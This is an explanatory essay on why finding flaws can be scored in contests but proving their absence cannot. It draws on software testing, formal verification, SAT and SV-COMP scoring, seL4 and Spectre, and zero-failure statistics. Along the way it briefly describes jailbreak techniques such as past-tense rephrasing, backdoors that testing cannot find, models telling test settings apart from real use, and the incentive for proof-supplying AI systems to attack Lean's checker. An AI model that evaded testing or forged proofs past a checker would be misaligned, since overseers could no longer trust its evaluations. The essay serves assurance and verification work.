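# Why finding flaws can be scored in a contest and showing their absence cannot

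## What flaw-finding contests reward and what safety assurance requires

A flaw-finding contest rewards people for showing that a computer system can fail. The sponsor names a system and a rule that the system must keep, and entrants who break the rule under the agreed conditions win money, points or a place in a ranking. Software companies have run such contests on their products for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now run them on the safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon. Safety assurance aims to give good grounds for believing that a system is safe enough to use. The two activities use many of the same people and attacks, but an unclaimed prize is not enough to show that a system is sound, for largely logical reasons, though its sponsor may well conclude that it is.

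### The basic terms

A flaw is any input, bug or hidden behaviour that makes a system break a safety or security requirement in its specification, which states precisely what the system must and must not do. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 has a flaw only because its makers and users agree on what addition is.

The people who attack a system to find its flaws form the red team, and those who build, defend or inspect it form the blue team. When a bank hires outsiders to break into its payment system, the outsiders are red and the bank's security staff are blue. The colours come from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces them to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for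 the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, when it used red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. For example, a customer might discover that she can change the price of a television in an online shop by editing the page's web address. If she reports this, the shop might fix the page and pay her 500 dollars. Several AI developers run such programmes, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments.

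A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are very simple. One example that Bengio and colleagues cite is putting a harmful request in the past tense, so that the user asks how people used to do something instead of how to do it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few.

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a program or model so that it appears only when a secret trigger is present. For example, a login page might check every real user's password correctly but let in anyone who types a certain nonsense word as the username.

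A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A hospital that wants software to draft its discharge letters could argue that the software rarely gets a dose wrong, that a doctor reads every letter before it is sent, and that a pharmacist would catch most of the errors the doctor missed. The hospital would need evidence for each claim. A developer or regulator can use the safety case to decide whether the system goes into service.

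### One opened lock and a million failures

A bounty hunter who finds a flaw claims that some input breaks the system. The strongest possible claim in a safety case is that no input does. If F(x) means "input x breaks the system", the first claim is ∃x F(x) and the second is ∀x ¬F(x). Each negates the other, so exactly one is true. Real safety cases often rest on weaker claims, such as that failures are rare or that somebody will contain them, but even these cover inputs that nobody has tried.

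A combination lock illustrates the difference between looking for evidence that a flaw exists and looking for evidence that none does. The lock takes a ten-digit code and is specified to open for the owner's code and no other. The owner has heard a rumour that the factory left a hidden master code in every lock of this model.

If a locksmith opens a lock by typing ten digits that are not the owner's code, he has proved that the lock is flawed. The owner can check this by typing the same digits herself. She doesn't need to know how he found them, whether he is honest, or how many other codes he tried.

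Now suppose he tries a million different codes and the lock stays shut. At one code per second, this takes him about eleven and a half days. There are ten billion possible codes, so if the factory picked its master code at random, his search had a 0.01 per cent chance of finding it. Trying every code would take about 317 years. The owner has learned only that those million codes don't open the lock.

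How much she learned also depends on which codes he chose. She would learn much more from a million codes picked by someone who once worked at the factory and knows how its engineers choose numbers than from a million in numerical order. Even if he tried every code, he would have settled the question only for codes, and a strong magnet might still open the lock.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known statement of this point in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), first written in August 1969. He wrote that testing a program can reveal that it has bugs but can never establish that it has none. *Structured programming*, a shorter working paper of his from the same month, contains the same sentence and explains that a program has too many possible inputs for anyone to demonstrate its correctness by testing a sample.

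Dijkstra's own example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He added that the circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but that its users still want every one to be right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will need. The problem is worse in security, because an attacker searches for the rare failures that an ordinary user would meet only by bad luck, and can exploit one repeatedly after finding it.

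The claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by testing every input. A three-digit lock, for example, has a thousand codes, and one person can try them all in an afternoon.

*Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970), records a disagreement about testing at a NATO conference near Rome in October 1969. The computer scientist Alan Perlis held that a limited number of test cases, properly studied, would exhaust the problem, and that the hard part was picking the right ones. Dijkstra's reply comes next in the printed discussion: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Perlis had a point, since testing a few cases is decisive if they represent all the others. But knowing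 that they do requires understanding how the program works inside, which passing the tests does not provide.

Peter Lucas then described an error in how a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions) set aside memory. Neither the compiler's writers nor the product test had found it. His colleagues in Vienna discovered it when they applied a formal method to the mechanism. Another participant asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, and Lucas answered that nobody knows.

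Showing that an AI model has no flaws is harder still, because it has too many possible inputs to test and its inner workings are poorly understood. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ different strings. Most are nonsense, but a model will accept them all. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output. They add that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, as engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a flaw that does not appear in testing might still appear in use.

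### What a judge can score

A contest needs a score that the judge can check, rules that rank one entrant's result against another's, and a prize that the sponsor can afford. A discovered flaw does well on all three counts because the finder can hand over a witness, a demonstration that someone else can check, such as a file that crashes the program or a prompt that draws out a forbidden answer. The judge can run the witness to see whether it works. The rules can rank witnesses by number, date or severity, with a universal jailbreak above a narrow one. The sponsor can set the prize in advance and owes nothing until someone submits a witness.

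It is much harder to run a contest for showing that a system has no flaws. An entrant who reports after a month that he found nothing may have searched skillfully, not searched at all, or found a flaw and sold it elsewhere, and the judge cannot tell which. A log of a million failed attempts would prove that he made them, but anyone can generate a million weak attempts by machine. To rank two such logs, the judge would need to know where flaws are likely to be, which is what the sponsor was hoping to learn. Paying entrants who find nothing makes the problem worse, because a careful searcher is more likely than a careless one to find a flaw and lose the fee.

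There are ways round this. If someone can produce a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a judge can check it. Organisers can also plant a flaw and score inspectors on whether they find it. An ordinary bounty uses neither method, and the only thing of value an entrant can deliver is a break.

The scoring may partly explain a complaint that people in the field make about their own practice. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a broad exercise in questioning a plan's assumptions and has shrunk, in AI, to a search for faults in individual models. They would rather have teams ask what they did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions. That question suits a design review but works poorly in a contest, because two teams can give thoughtful and quite different answers and no judge can run either one to see whether it works.

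### One flaw against all of them

The red team needs only one input that works, while the blue team, if its job is to keep every attacker out, succeeds only if there is none. The blue team therefore has to deal with every flaw, including kinds that nobody has described yet, and fixing one leaves the others open. Cormac Herley, a security researcher, has argued from a similar imbalance that no observation can refute certain common claims about security.

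The blue team's task gets harder as the system grows. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of a program's N components has a probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of about pᴺ of being correct. For a thousand components, that is about 37 per cent when p is 99.9 per cent, and about 0.004 per cent when p is 99 per cent. The formula treats the components as independent, which real ones seldom are, but it shows why a system made of very good parts can still be almost certain to contain a flaw.

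All this is a claim about prevention. A defender who can notice an attack and respond to it has other chances. Suppose the lock freezes after ten wrong codes and rings a bell in the guard's office. The master code is still in there, so the claim that no other code opens the lock is as false as it ever was. Yet a thief who has to guess now gets ten tries at ten thousand million codes, a chance of one in a thousand million. (A thief who already knows the master code gets in on the first try, and the bell never rings.)

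In a computer network, the defenders can even have the advantage. An intruder has to get in, move from machine to machine, find what he wants and take it. If the defenders monitor every stage, they only have to catch him once. Some cybersecurity red-team exercises therefore test detection and response as well as perimeter defenses, as Majumdar and colleagues note.

AI developers can similarly monitor conversations for signs of misuse, close the accounts of malicious users, and layer several safeguards, which security engineers call defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe these measures and their limits. Some misuse is hard to detect, and users can sometimes get a harmful result by breaking the task into smaller steps. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer has no account to close. A quick response also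 helps little if the attacker needed only one answer.

The meaning of a win therefore depends on which defenses a contest leaves active. If entrants get unlimited attempts and nobody closes their accounts, the contest measures only prevention. A win then proves that the flaw exists, but not that a real attacker could have found and used it before somebody noticed.

### When nobody wins

If nobody reports a qualifying flaw in a test or contest, the system may have no such flaw, but there are many other possible explanations. The prize may have been too small to attract good attackers, or the time too short. The rules may have excluded the method that would have worked. Somebody may have found a flaw and not reported it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long objected to treating a contest that nobody wins as evidence of security.

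It was already clear at the Rome conference that users may report few errors for reasons other than the quality of the software. Hopkins said there that each release of IBM's operating system OS/360 had about 1,000 errors, a number that seemed reasonably constant, and he asked whether it bore any relation to the number of errors actually in the system. According to Buxton and Randell's account, he passed on a suggestion that users reported little just after a release because they had too many problems, and little towards its end because a new release would soon bring a whole new set. If so, a manager would have been badly wrong to take either lull as a sign of quality.

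Interpreting a null result requires at least an estimate of the detection probability, the chance that the contest would have reported a flaw if one existed. For the locksmith that chance was one in ten thousand, so his failure meant almost nothing. If it had been 99 in 100, his failure would have been good news for the owner. A null result may also help estimate the cost to break, the money or effort an attacker needs to find a working attack. It can set only a lower bound, because it shows that people with a certain amount of skill, time and incentive did not succeed. Sponsors seldom know either quantity when they announce that their prize is still unclaimed.

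## When the absence of flaws can be proved

A sponsor whose prize goes unclaimed has to guess how likely it is that the entrants missed a flaw. A proof can remove that guesswork because it covers every input, including those nobody would think to try. Some contests award points for such proofs, but they can do so only where someone has stated the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check it. Even then, the proof holds for a mathematical description of the system, which may differ from the system people use.

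### Short witnesses and long proofs

Suppose an office door has an electronic controller that receives two signals: whether someone has shown a valid badge, and whether it is night. The specification forbids the door to open at night without a badge. The controller opens the door if someone has shown a badge or if it is not night. With b for "badge" and n for "night", a flaw is any choice of values that makes this formula true:

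(b or not n) and n and not b

The bracket means that the door opens, and the rest means that it is night and nobody has shown a badge. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its letters makes the whole formula true. This one is unsatisfiable because its last two parts require n to be true and b to be false, which makes the bracket false. This proves that the controller never breaks its rule.

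Now a fire inspector asks for the door to open whenever the fire alarm rings. With f for "alarm", the formula becomes:

(b or not n or f) and n and not b

Setting n to true, b to false and f to true satisfies it, so a burglar can get in at night by setting off the alarm. Those three values are a witness, and anyone can check them by putting them into the formula. (The office may decide that it prefers an open door to a locked one in a fire, in which case it needs a new specification.)

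If the controller had 100 signals, a witness would be a list of 100 values, which a computer could still check almost instantly. But showing that no witness exists by trying every combination would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, and the 2⁵⁴ multiplications in Dijkstra's example were already too many. A clever argument might prove it in a few lines, as it did for the door with two signals, but nobody knows a method that always produces a short argument.

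In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP, because the satisfying values are the certificate. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Does the door stay shut whenever it should?" is in coNP, because one bad combination proves that the answer is no. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

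A proof that something doesn't exist can be far larger than an example showing that it does. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2016), Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. This is possible for n = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours is enough to show it. It is impossible for n = 7,825, and the proof their computers produced took up almost 200 terabytes.

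Programs can be harder to check than formulas because they may run forever or accept inputs of any length. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, points to Rice's theorem, which implies that no single algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about behaviour for all programs. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program has no flaws, and engineers can write the program in a way that makes the proof easier.

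### Contests that award points for absence

The SAT Competition is a contest between solvers, programs that decide whether formulas are satisfiable. Its organisers took years to require evidence for both possible answers. In the 2011 main track, a solver that answered "satisfiable" had to print the satisfying values, but a solver that answered "unsatisfiable" did not have to supply a proof. The general rules of the SAT Competition (2013) still treated an "unsatisfiable" answer as wrong only if another solver had shown the formula to be satisfiable, so the error would have gone unnoticed if every solver had missed the solution.

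The SAT Competition already had a special track in 2011 for solvers that could give a proof when they answered "unsatisfiable", and its 2013 rules required such a proof in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas. *Certified UNSAT* (2020) extended the requirement to every solver in the main track. Under the *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* for the 2026 contest, a single incorrect proof or wrong set of satisfying values disqualifies a solver.

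Such a proof is a list of extra clauses, which are "or" statements like the bracket in the door formula. In the simplest format, the checker assumes that a new clause is false and works out what this forces the other letters to be. If it reaches a contradiction, it accepts the clause and can use it to check later ones. The last clause on the list is empty. Nothing can satisfy an empty clause, so nothing can satisfy the original formula either. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it doesn't have to find the argument, which is the hard part. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists several formally verified checkers. A judge who trusts one of these can accept a proof without trusting the solver that produced it.

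A related contest, SMT-COMP (2025), has a similar rule. Its solvers handle formulas that can include arithmetic. In one part of the contest, they must pick out a set of constraints that contradict each other, and they get no point if no solver can verify the contradiction.

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) applies the idea to computer programs. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. According to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, the answer "true" means that no path through the program violates the specification, and "false" means that at least one path does. The tool has to produce a witness for either answer. For "false", the witness describes a failing run. For "true", it typically lists invariants, which are facts that hold every time the program reaches a certain point, such as that a counter never exceeds the length of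 a list. A second tool, called a validator, uses the invariants to check the verdict.

Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, gives the points, which the organisers had not changed since 2021:

| Answer | If right and confirmed | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (the program satisfies the property) | +2 | −32 |
| "False" (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

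A wrong "true" loses twice as many points as a wrong "false", but a right "true" also earns twice as many as a right "false". If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is 2p − 32(1 − p) for "true" and p − 16(1 − p) for "false". Both are positive only if p is above 94.1 per cent. The rules therefore require no more confidence for "true" than for "false", even though a missed flaw is worse than a false alarm. A sponsor who thought a missed flaw disastrous would have to raise the penalty for a wrong "true" relative to the reward for a right one. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the threshold for "true" would be 99.9 per cent.

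SV-COMP can impose these penalties because every task comes with an expected verdict, whereas the sponsor of a bounty does not know whether the product contains a flaw. Participants can inspect the results and challenge a task's expected verdict before the scores become final (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*). The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in the programming language C.

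The asymmetry remains even where the absence of flaws can be proved. According to Beyer and Strejček, every category supports witnesses for violations, but several, including all the memory-safety categories, have no format for correctness witnesses, and others accept them only on a trial basis. Without a correctness witness, a validator has nothing to check, so scoring has to rely on the expected verdict.

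Finding flaws and proving their absence are also different skills. SV-COMP's organisers already had a ranking that counted only points for "false" answers, and in 2026 they added one for "true" answers. The tool Symbiotic ranked first for finding violations but outside the top three for proving correctness. UAutomizer ranked first for proving correctness and third for finding violations.

### What observation cannot settle

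All these contests judge formulas and programs against exact properties. But people who ask whether a system is secure usually want to know whether it will be harmed, and Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show that it won't be.

He considers the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A break-in shows that a system was not in the set. But observers can never confirm that a system is in the set, because even if nobody has broken into it yet, somebody may do so tomorrow.

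No observation can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security. To refute the claim that a password must have at least eight characters, for example, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley says he used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. By his own argument, a believer in longer passwords can reply that he has been lucky so far.

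One successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is *sufficient*. New attacks therefore give people reasons to add measures, but no experience counts as a reason to remove one. Herley thinks this explains why users face long lists of security advice that nobody can rank by importance. He cites a calculation by Dinei Florêncio and colleagues about the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, a user would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule may protect against some attack, but treating all of them as necessary can demand more than anyone can do.

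Herley argues that the claim that a measure improves security, even if it isn't necessary, is also hard to refute. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on ships with and without them do not show that lifeboats are useless. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would need millions of users and several years to detect any benefit from a measure against it. He proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A sponsor could do this with a contest, by offering the same prize for breaking the same system with a safeguard on and with it off. If attackers broke both versions equally fast, the result would be evidence against the safeguard, at least for attacks of that kind.

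Herley's argument also applies only to security claims with no time limit. A contest can confirm a claim that nobody will break a filter in the next 30 days, but that claim is much weaker than the one its sponsor would like to make. The argument does not show that years without a discovered flaw are worthless as evidence. Such evidence can make a flaw less probable without ruling it out, and Herley regards probabilistic methods as useful when they make realistic assumptions about attackers.

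Böhme is more hopeful about what developers can learn from attacks. He draws on the philosophers Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting its theories, and Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems improve when people find counterexamples. Böhme proposes that a developer use some method to protect a program and then invite attacks, for example through a bug bounty. When an attack succeeds, the developer fixes the program, works out why the method missed the flaw, and improves the method so that it would catch similar ones. The process then repeats. Böhme would apply it even to proofs. A successful attack on a verified program can reveal a missing property, a false assumption or a bug in the proof software, which the engineers can correct before proving the program again.

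This answers part of Herley's complaint. A team that follows the loop learns from attacks which claims of sufficiency were wrong and why, so it should make fewer mistakes of the same type. But no step in the loop shows that a defence is unnecessary, so defences still accumulate. Böhme's algorithm also runs for as long as someone can find a counterexample, but in practice a team will stop when nobody has found one for a while. That is a null result, and Böhme accepts that a system can seem secure merely because nobody has had enough reason to attack it.

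### A proof and a red team on the same aircraft

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried combining proof and attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. *The HACMS Program* (2017), by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, describes the work. At first, a red team easily took over a small drone. The engineers then rebuilt its software using programming languages that exclude common memory errors and components that had machine-checked proofs.

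The programme then moved on to Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. An important component was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. The red team had six weeks and started with access to the part of the onboard system that ran the camera, but it could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

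This null result is more informative than most. The proof covered every possible input to the kernel, more than any red team could try. The red team attacked a real aircraft, including the unverified software and the places where the engineers' assumptions might have been wrong. Because the attackers started on the inside, they could spend their six weeks looking for a way out, which must have raised their chance of finding one if there was one. The helicopter as a whole was not necessarily secure, because the engineers had verified only parts of its software and had proved nothing about the radio, the sensors or the processor.

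### What the proofs left out

Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, argue that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks. Whether the system meets the assumptions of a proof is an empirical question. In their view, a proof is useful because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". An engineer with a proof can examine those few assumptions closely instead of worrying about many other things.

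Herley's earlier paper divides those assumptions into two kinds. Some are about what an attacker cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. If one of these is wrong, a successful attack can expose the error. Others are about what an attacker can do, such as steal the file in which a company stores its passwords in scrambled form. If one of these is wrong, the engineers have defended against an attack that will never come, and they cannot discover this from anything they observe.

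The microkernel seL4 is a famous example of the first problem. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of code. In 2013 they proved that a program running on it cannot learn another program's secrets unless the rules allow it. Böhme recounts that the Spectre attack violated this guarantee four years later.

Spectre exploits the guesses that modern processors make to save time. When a program reaches a fork, the processor guesses which way it will go and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the results away, but the discarded work has already changed the contents of its fast memory, which affects how long later steps take. An attacker who measures those times can work out data he is not allowed to read. Nobody had found a mistake in the proof, but its mathematical model of the computer did not include these differences in time.

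Böhme explains that repairing the guarantee would also require seL4 to have a "constant-time" property, meaning that its timing does not depend on secrets, and that someone would have to define this property exactly. A rule about the forks at which processors guess would deal with Spectre, but a related attack called Meltdown calls for a rule about which data the processor has in its fast memory. Future processors may have other shortcuts that leak in other ways, and nobody can list them all in advance.

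The assumptions behind a security proof can fail even when engineers have written them down. Böhme describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two designs, each with a security proof, for protected areas inside small processors. They identified nine assumptions, for instance that a protected program cannot reach unprotected memory, and found a successful attack for each.

These individual failures might be exceptional. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked more systematically, examining three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other even when messages go missing or a machine crashes, and is notoriously hard to get right. The researchers read the code, wrote test cases and subjected the systems to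 many faulty network and file operations.

They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. Verdi's shim, for example, relied on the operating system to deliver each request whole, so the server could crash when only part of one arrived. Chapar accepted duplicate network messages and applied them again, so a user could see a reply without the request that prompted it, which the system was designed to prevent. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools were in a way worse, because they could lead the tools to approve incorrect programs.

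Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the step-by-step rules by which the computers reach agreement, but found none. When they analysed known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many protocol bugs. So the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The researchers caution that three systems and 16 bugs are small numbers, and that they may have missed some bugs. But engineers could learn from the results where to look next, because the bugs clustered in a few hundred lines of interface code. The team built a testing kit for that code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

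A more recent case is lean-zip, a file compression program discussed in the 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents wrote the program and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing programs and mathematical proofs that a computer checks. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

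The post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that they wouldn't discourage the attacker, then had an AI agent try to break the remaining code. The agent ran 16 automated testing programs for about 19 hours and made about 105 million attempts. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads the headers of archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file could crash it if the header gave the size of the data as several exabytes. The same file exposed a bug in Lean's runtime, the software on which every Lean program relies. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the request, and the total overflowed and wrapped round to about 23 bytes. The program then tried to put the data into that space.

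The compression theorem is also weaker than it looks. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, since "decompressing" by doing nothing gives back the original. The agents proved other things about lean-zip as well, so this isn't a criticism of their program, but it shows how easily readers can think a true theorem means more than it does. Böhme relays a report that a leading verification expert needed a full week to understand seL4's main proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

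### Proofs about neural networks

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large collection of simple arithmetic units, and engineers can prove some things about networks too. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between 0 and 1. Its single hidden unit computes 2x − 1 and replaces any negative result with 0, and the network subtracts the unit's value from 3. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the unit's value lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 2 and 3. If the specification forbids any output below 1.5, this proves that the network meets it for all of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1.

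Neural-network verifiers carry ranges like these through thousands of units, but the ranges can grow too wide. If a network computes the same value twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will put it between −1 and 1. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit's result is negative, but every split can double the work. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), proved that checking such networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP. They nevertheless verified properties of networks with 300 such units each, built for a system that prevents aircraft collisions.

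Later verifiers can handle much larger networks that classify images. They typically prove that, for one particular picture, no pixel change below a certain size will change the label. This protects against an attacker who can make only small changes, but not against one who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object, unless someone has specified those changes too.

The size of a chatbot's network is one obstacle to proving that it has no flaws. Another is that there is no agreed definition of a harmful output that a verifier could use. A list of household cleaners that give off poisonous gas when mixed could save a parent from a dangerous mistake or help somebody make the gas on purpose, and a test that looks only at the words cannot distinguish the two cases.

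A developer could define "harmful" as whatever an automatic filter flags. This would give a verifier a precise property to prove, but every mistake in the filter would carry over to the proof, and attackers would look for harmful answers that the filter misses. Böhme raises the same problem about "fairness" and "bias": nobody can be sure that a formal definition matches what people mean by the word.

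A jailbreak contest doesn't need such a definition. The judge only has to recognise harm in the answers entrants submit, and can argue about borderline cases one at a time. A proof of absence needs the definition beforehand, because it must also cover answers nobody has seen yet. Lacking a definition therefore weakens the defender's claim that there are no flaws much more than the attacker's claim to have found one.

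### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that developers combine a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee could be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

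The proposal is attractive because people may never understand how a powerful AI system reaches its decisions. If the system had to deliver a certificate with every plan, a much simpler program could check the certificate, just as people can check a SAT solver's proof without understanding the solver. This would also address hidden behaviour that testing is bad at finding, including some backdoors constructed so that no efficient test can detect them.

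Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can describe in enough detail or measure accurately enough for a strong proof. Herley and van Oorschot's argument leads to the same conclusion, because even a rigorous deduction cannot give a rigorous guarantee when it is combined with a less than rigorous claim about the world.

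Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim otherwise, since their guarantees hold relative to the world model. The disagreement is therefore about how good such models can become, which surely depends on the task. For a program that compresses files, the world model is little more than a description of the programming language, which already exists. For an AI system that advises on infectious diseases, it would have to include much of biology and the user's intentions. The proposal looks most promising for software and machines with narrow jobs, and weakest for the open-ended conversations tested in jailbreak contests. Bengio, who helped write the proposal, also chaired the 2026 report that found such assurances are not yet available for general-purpose AI.

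Each side can cite evidence from 2026. Lean-zip suggests that AI agents can now do much of the work of proving software correct, and the amount of work used to be the strongest practical objection to such proofs. But having AI systems supply the proofs also gives them a reason to attack the checker, and in July people found two ways to get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel, the small central program that decides whether a proof is valid.

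The Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The damage was limited because the bug did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released six days later, fixed a second bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did affect this procedure. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) told a security mailing list that the second bug allowed a forged proof of 0 = 1 with full checking switched on.

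Running a second, independent checker helps, and the one that Lean's developers recommend did not share the July bug. But Kumar showed that a forger could write a single proof that exploited both this bug in Lean and an unrelated one in the second checker. Both bugs now have fixes, and the developers have promised more testing and more independent checkers. They could also offer a bounty for such bugs, because a forged proof of 0 = 1 would give a judge clear evidence of a flaw.

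## What failure-free tests and unclaimed prizes show in numbers

Most systems have not been proven safe, so people judge their safety from tests and contests in which nothing went wrong. Statistics can quantify what such a record shows. The calculation is simple when testers pick their cases at random from ordinary use. It is much harder when the threat comes from people looking for the one case that fails, and an unclaimed prize is even harder to interpret.

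### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital buys a machine that sorts pills into boxes, and the machine fills 300 boxes without a mistake. If each box independently has the same unknown probability p of containing a mistake, the chance of 300 correct boxes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 5 per cent, this chance would be about two in ten million, so the hospital can dismiss that possibility. If p were 1 per cent, the chance would be 4.9 per cent, and if p were 0.1 per cent, it would be 74 per cent.

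When n trials produce no failures, statisticians often set the upper limit on the failure rate p at the value that would give a 5 per cent chance of that result. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 boxes, the exact limit is 0.99 per cent, and the rule gives 1 per cent.

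*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above about 6 per cent. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high upper limit, however safe the drug is.

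The limit means that if p were above 3/n, a test with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n. A probability for p itself requires a prior, which is a view of how likely the different values were before the test.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put everything they know into the prior, and that using the 95 per cent limit as a precaution can backfire. For example, an established operation might have a complication rate of 2 per cent, while a new one has had no complications in 100 patients. A surgeon who relied on the limit would put the new operation's rate at 3 per cent and reject it. But someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely would now be 87 per cent sure that the new operation was safer.

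### A billion hours without a failure

The rule of three works well for modest reliability claims, but extreme ones need more testing than anyone can do. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a critical system on an airliner have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. It cites a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

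If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). This chance falls to 0.05 when t ≈ 3/λ, so for a rate of one failure per billion hours, the tester needs about 3 billion failure-free hours. That would take one copy of the system 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running in parallel 342 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by a Bayesian method. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

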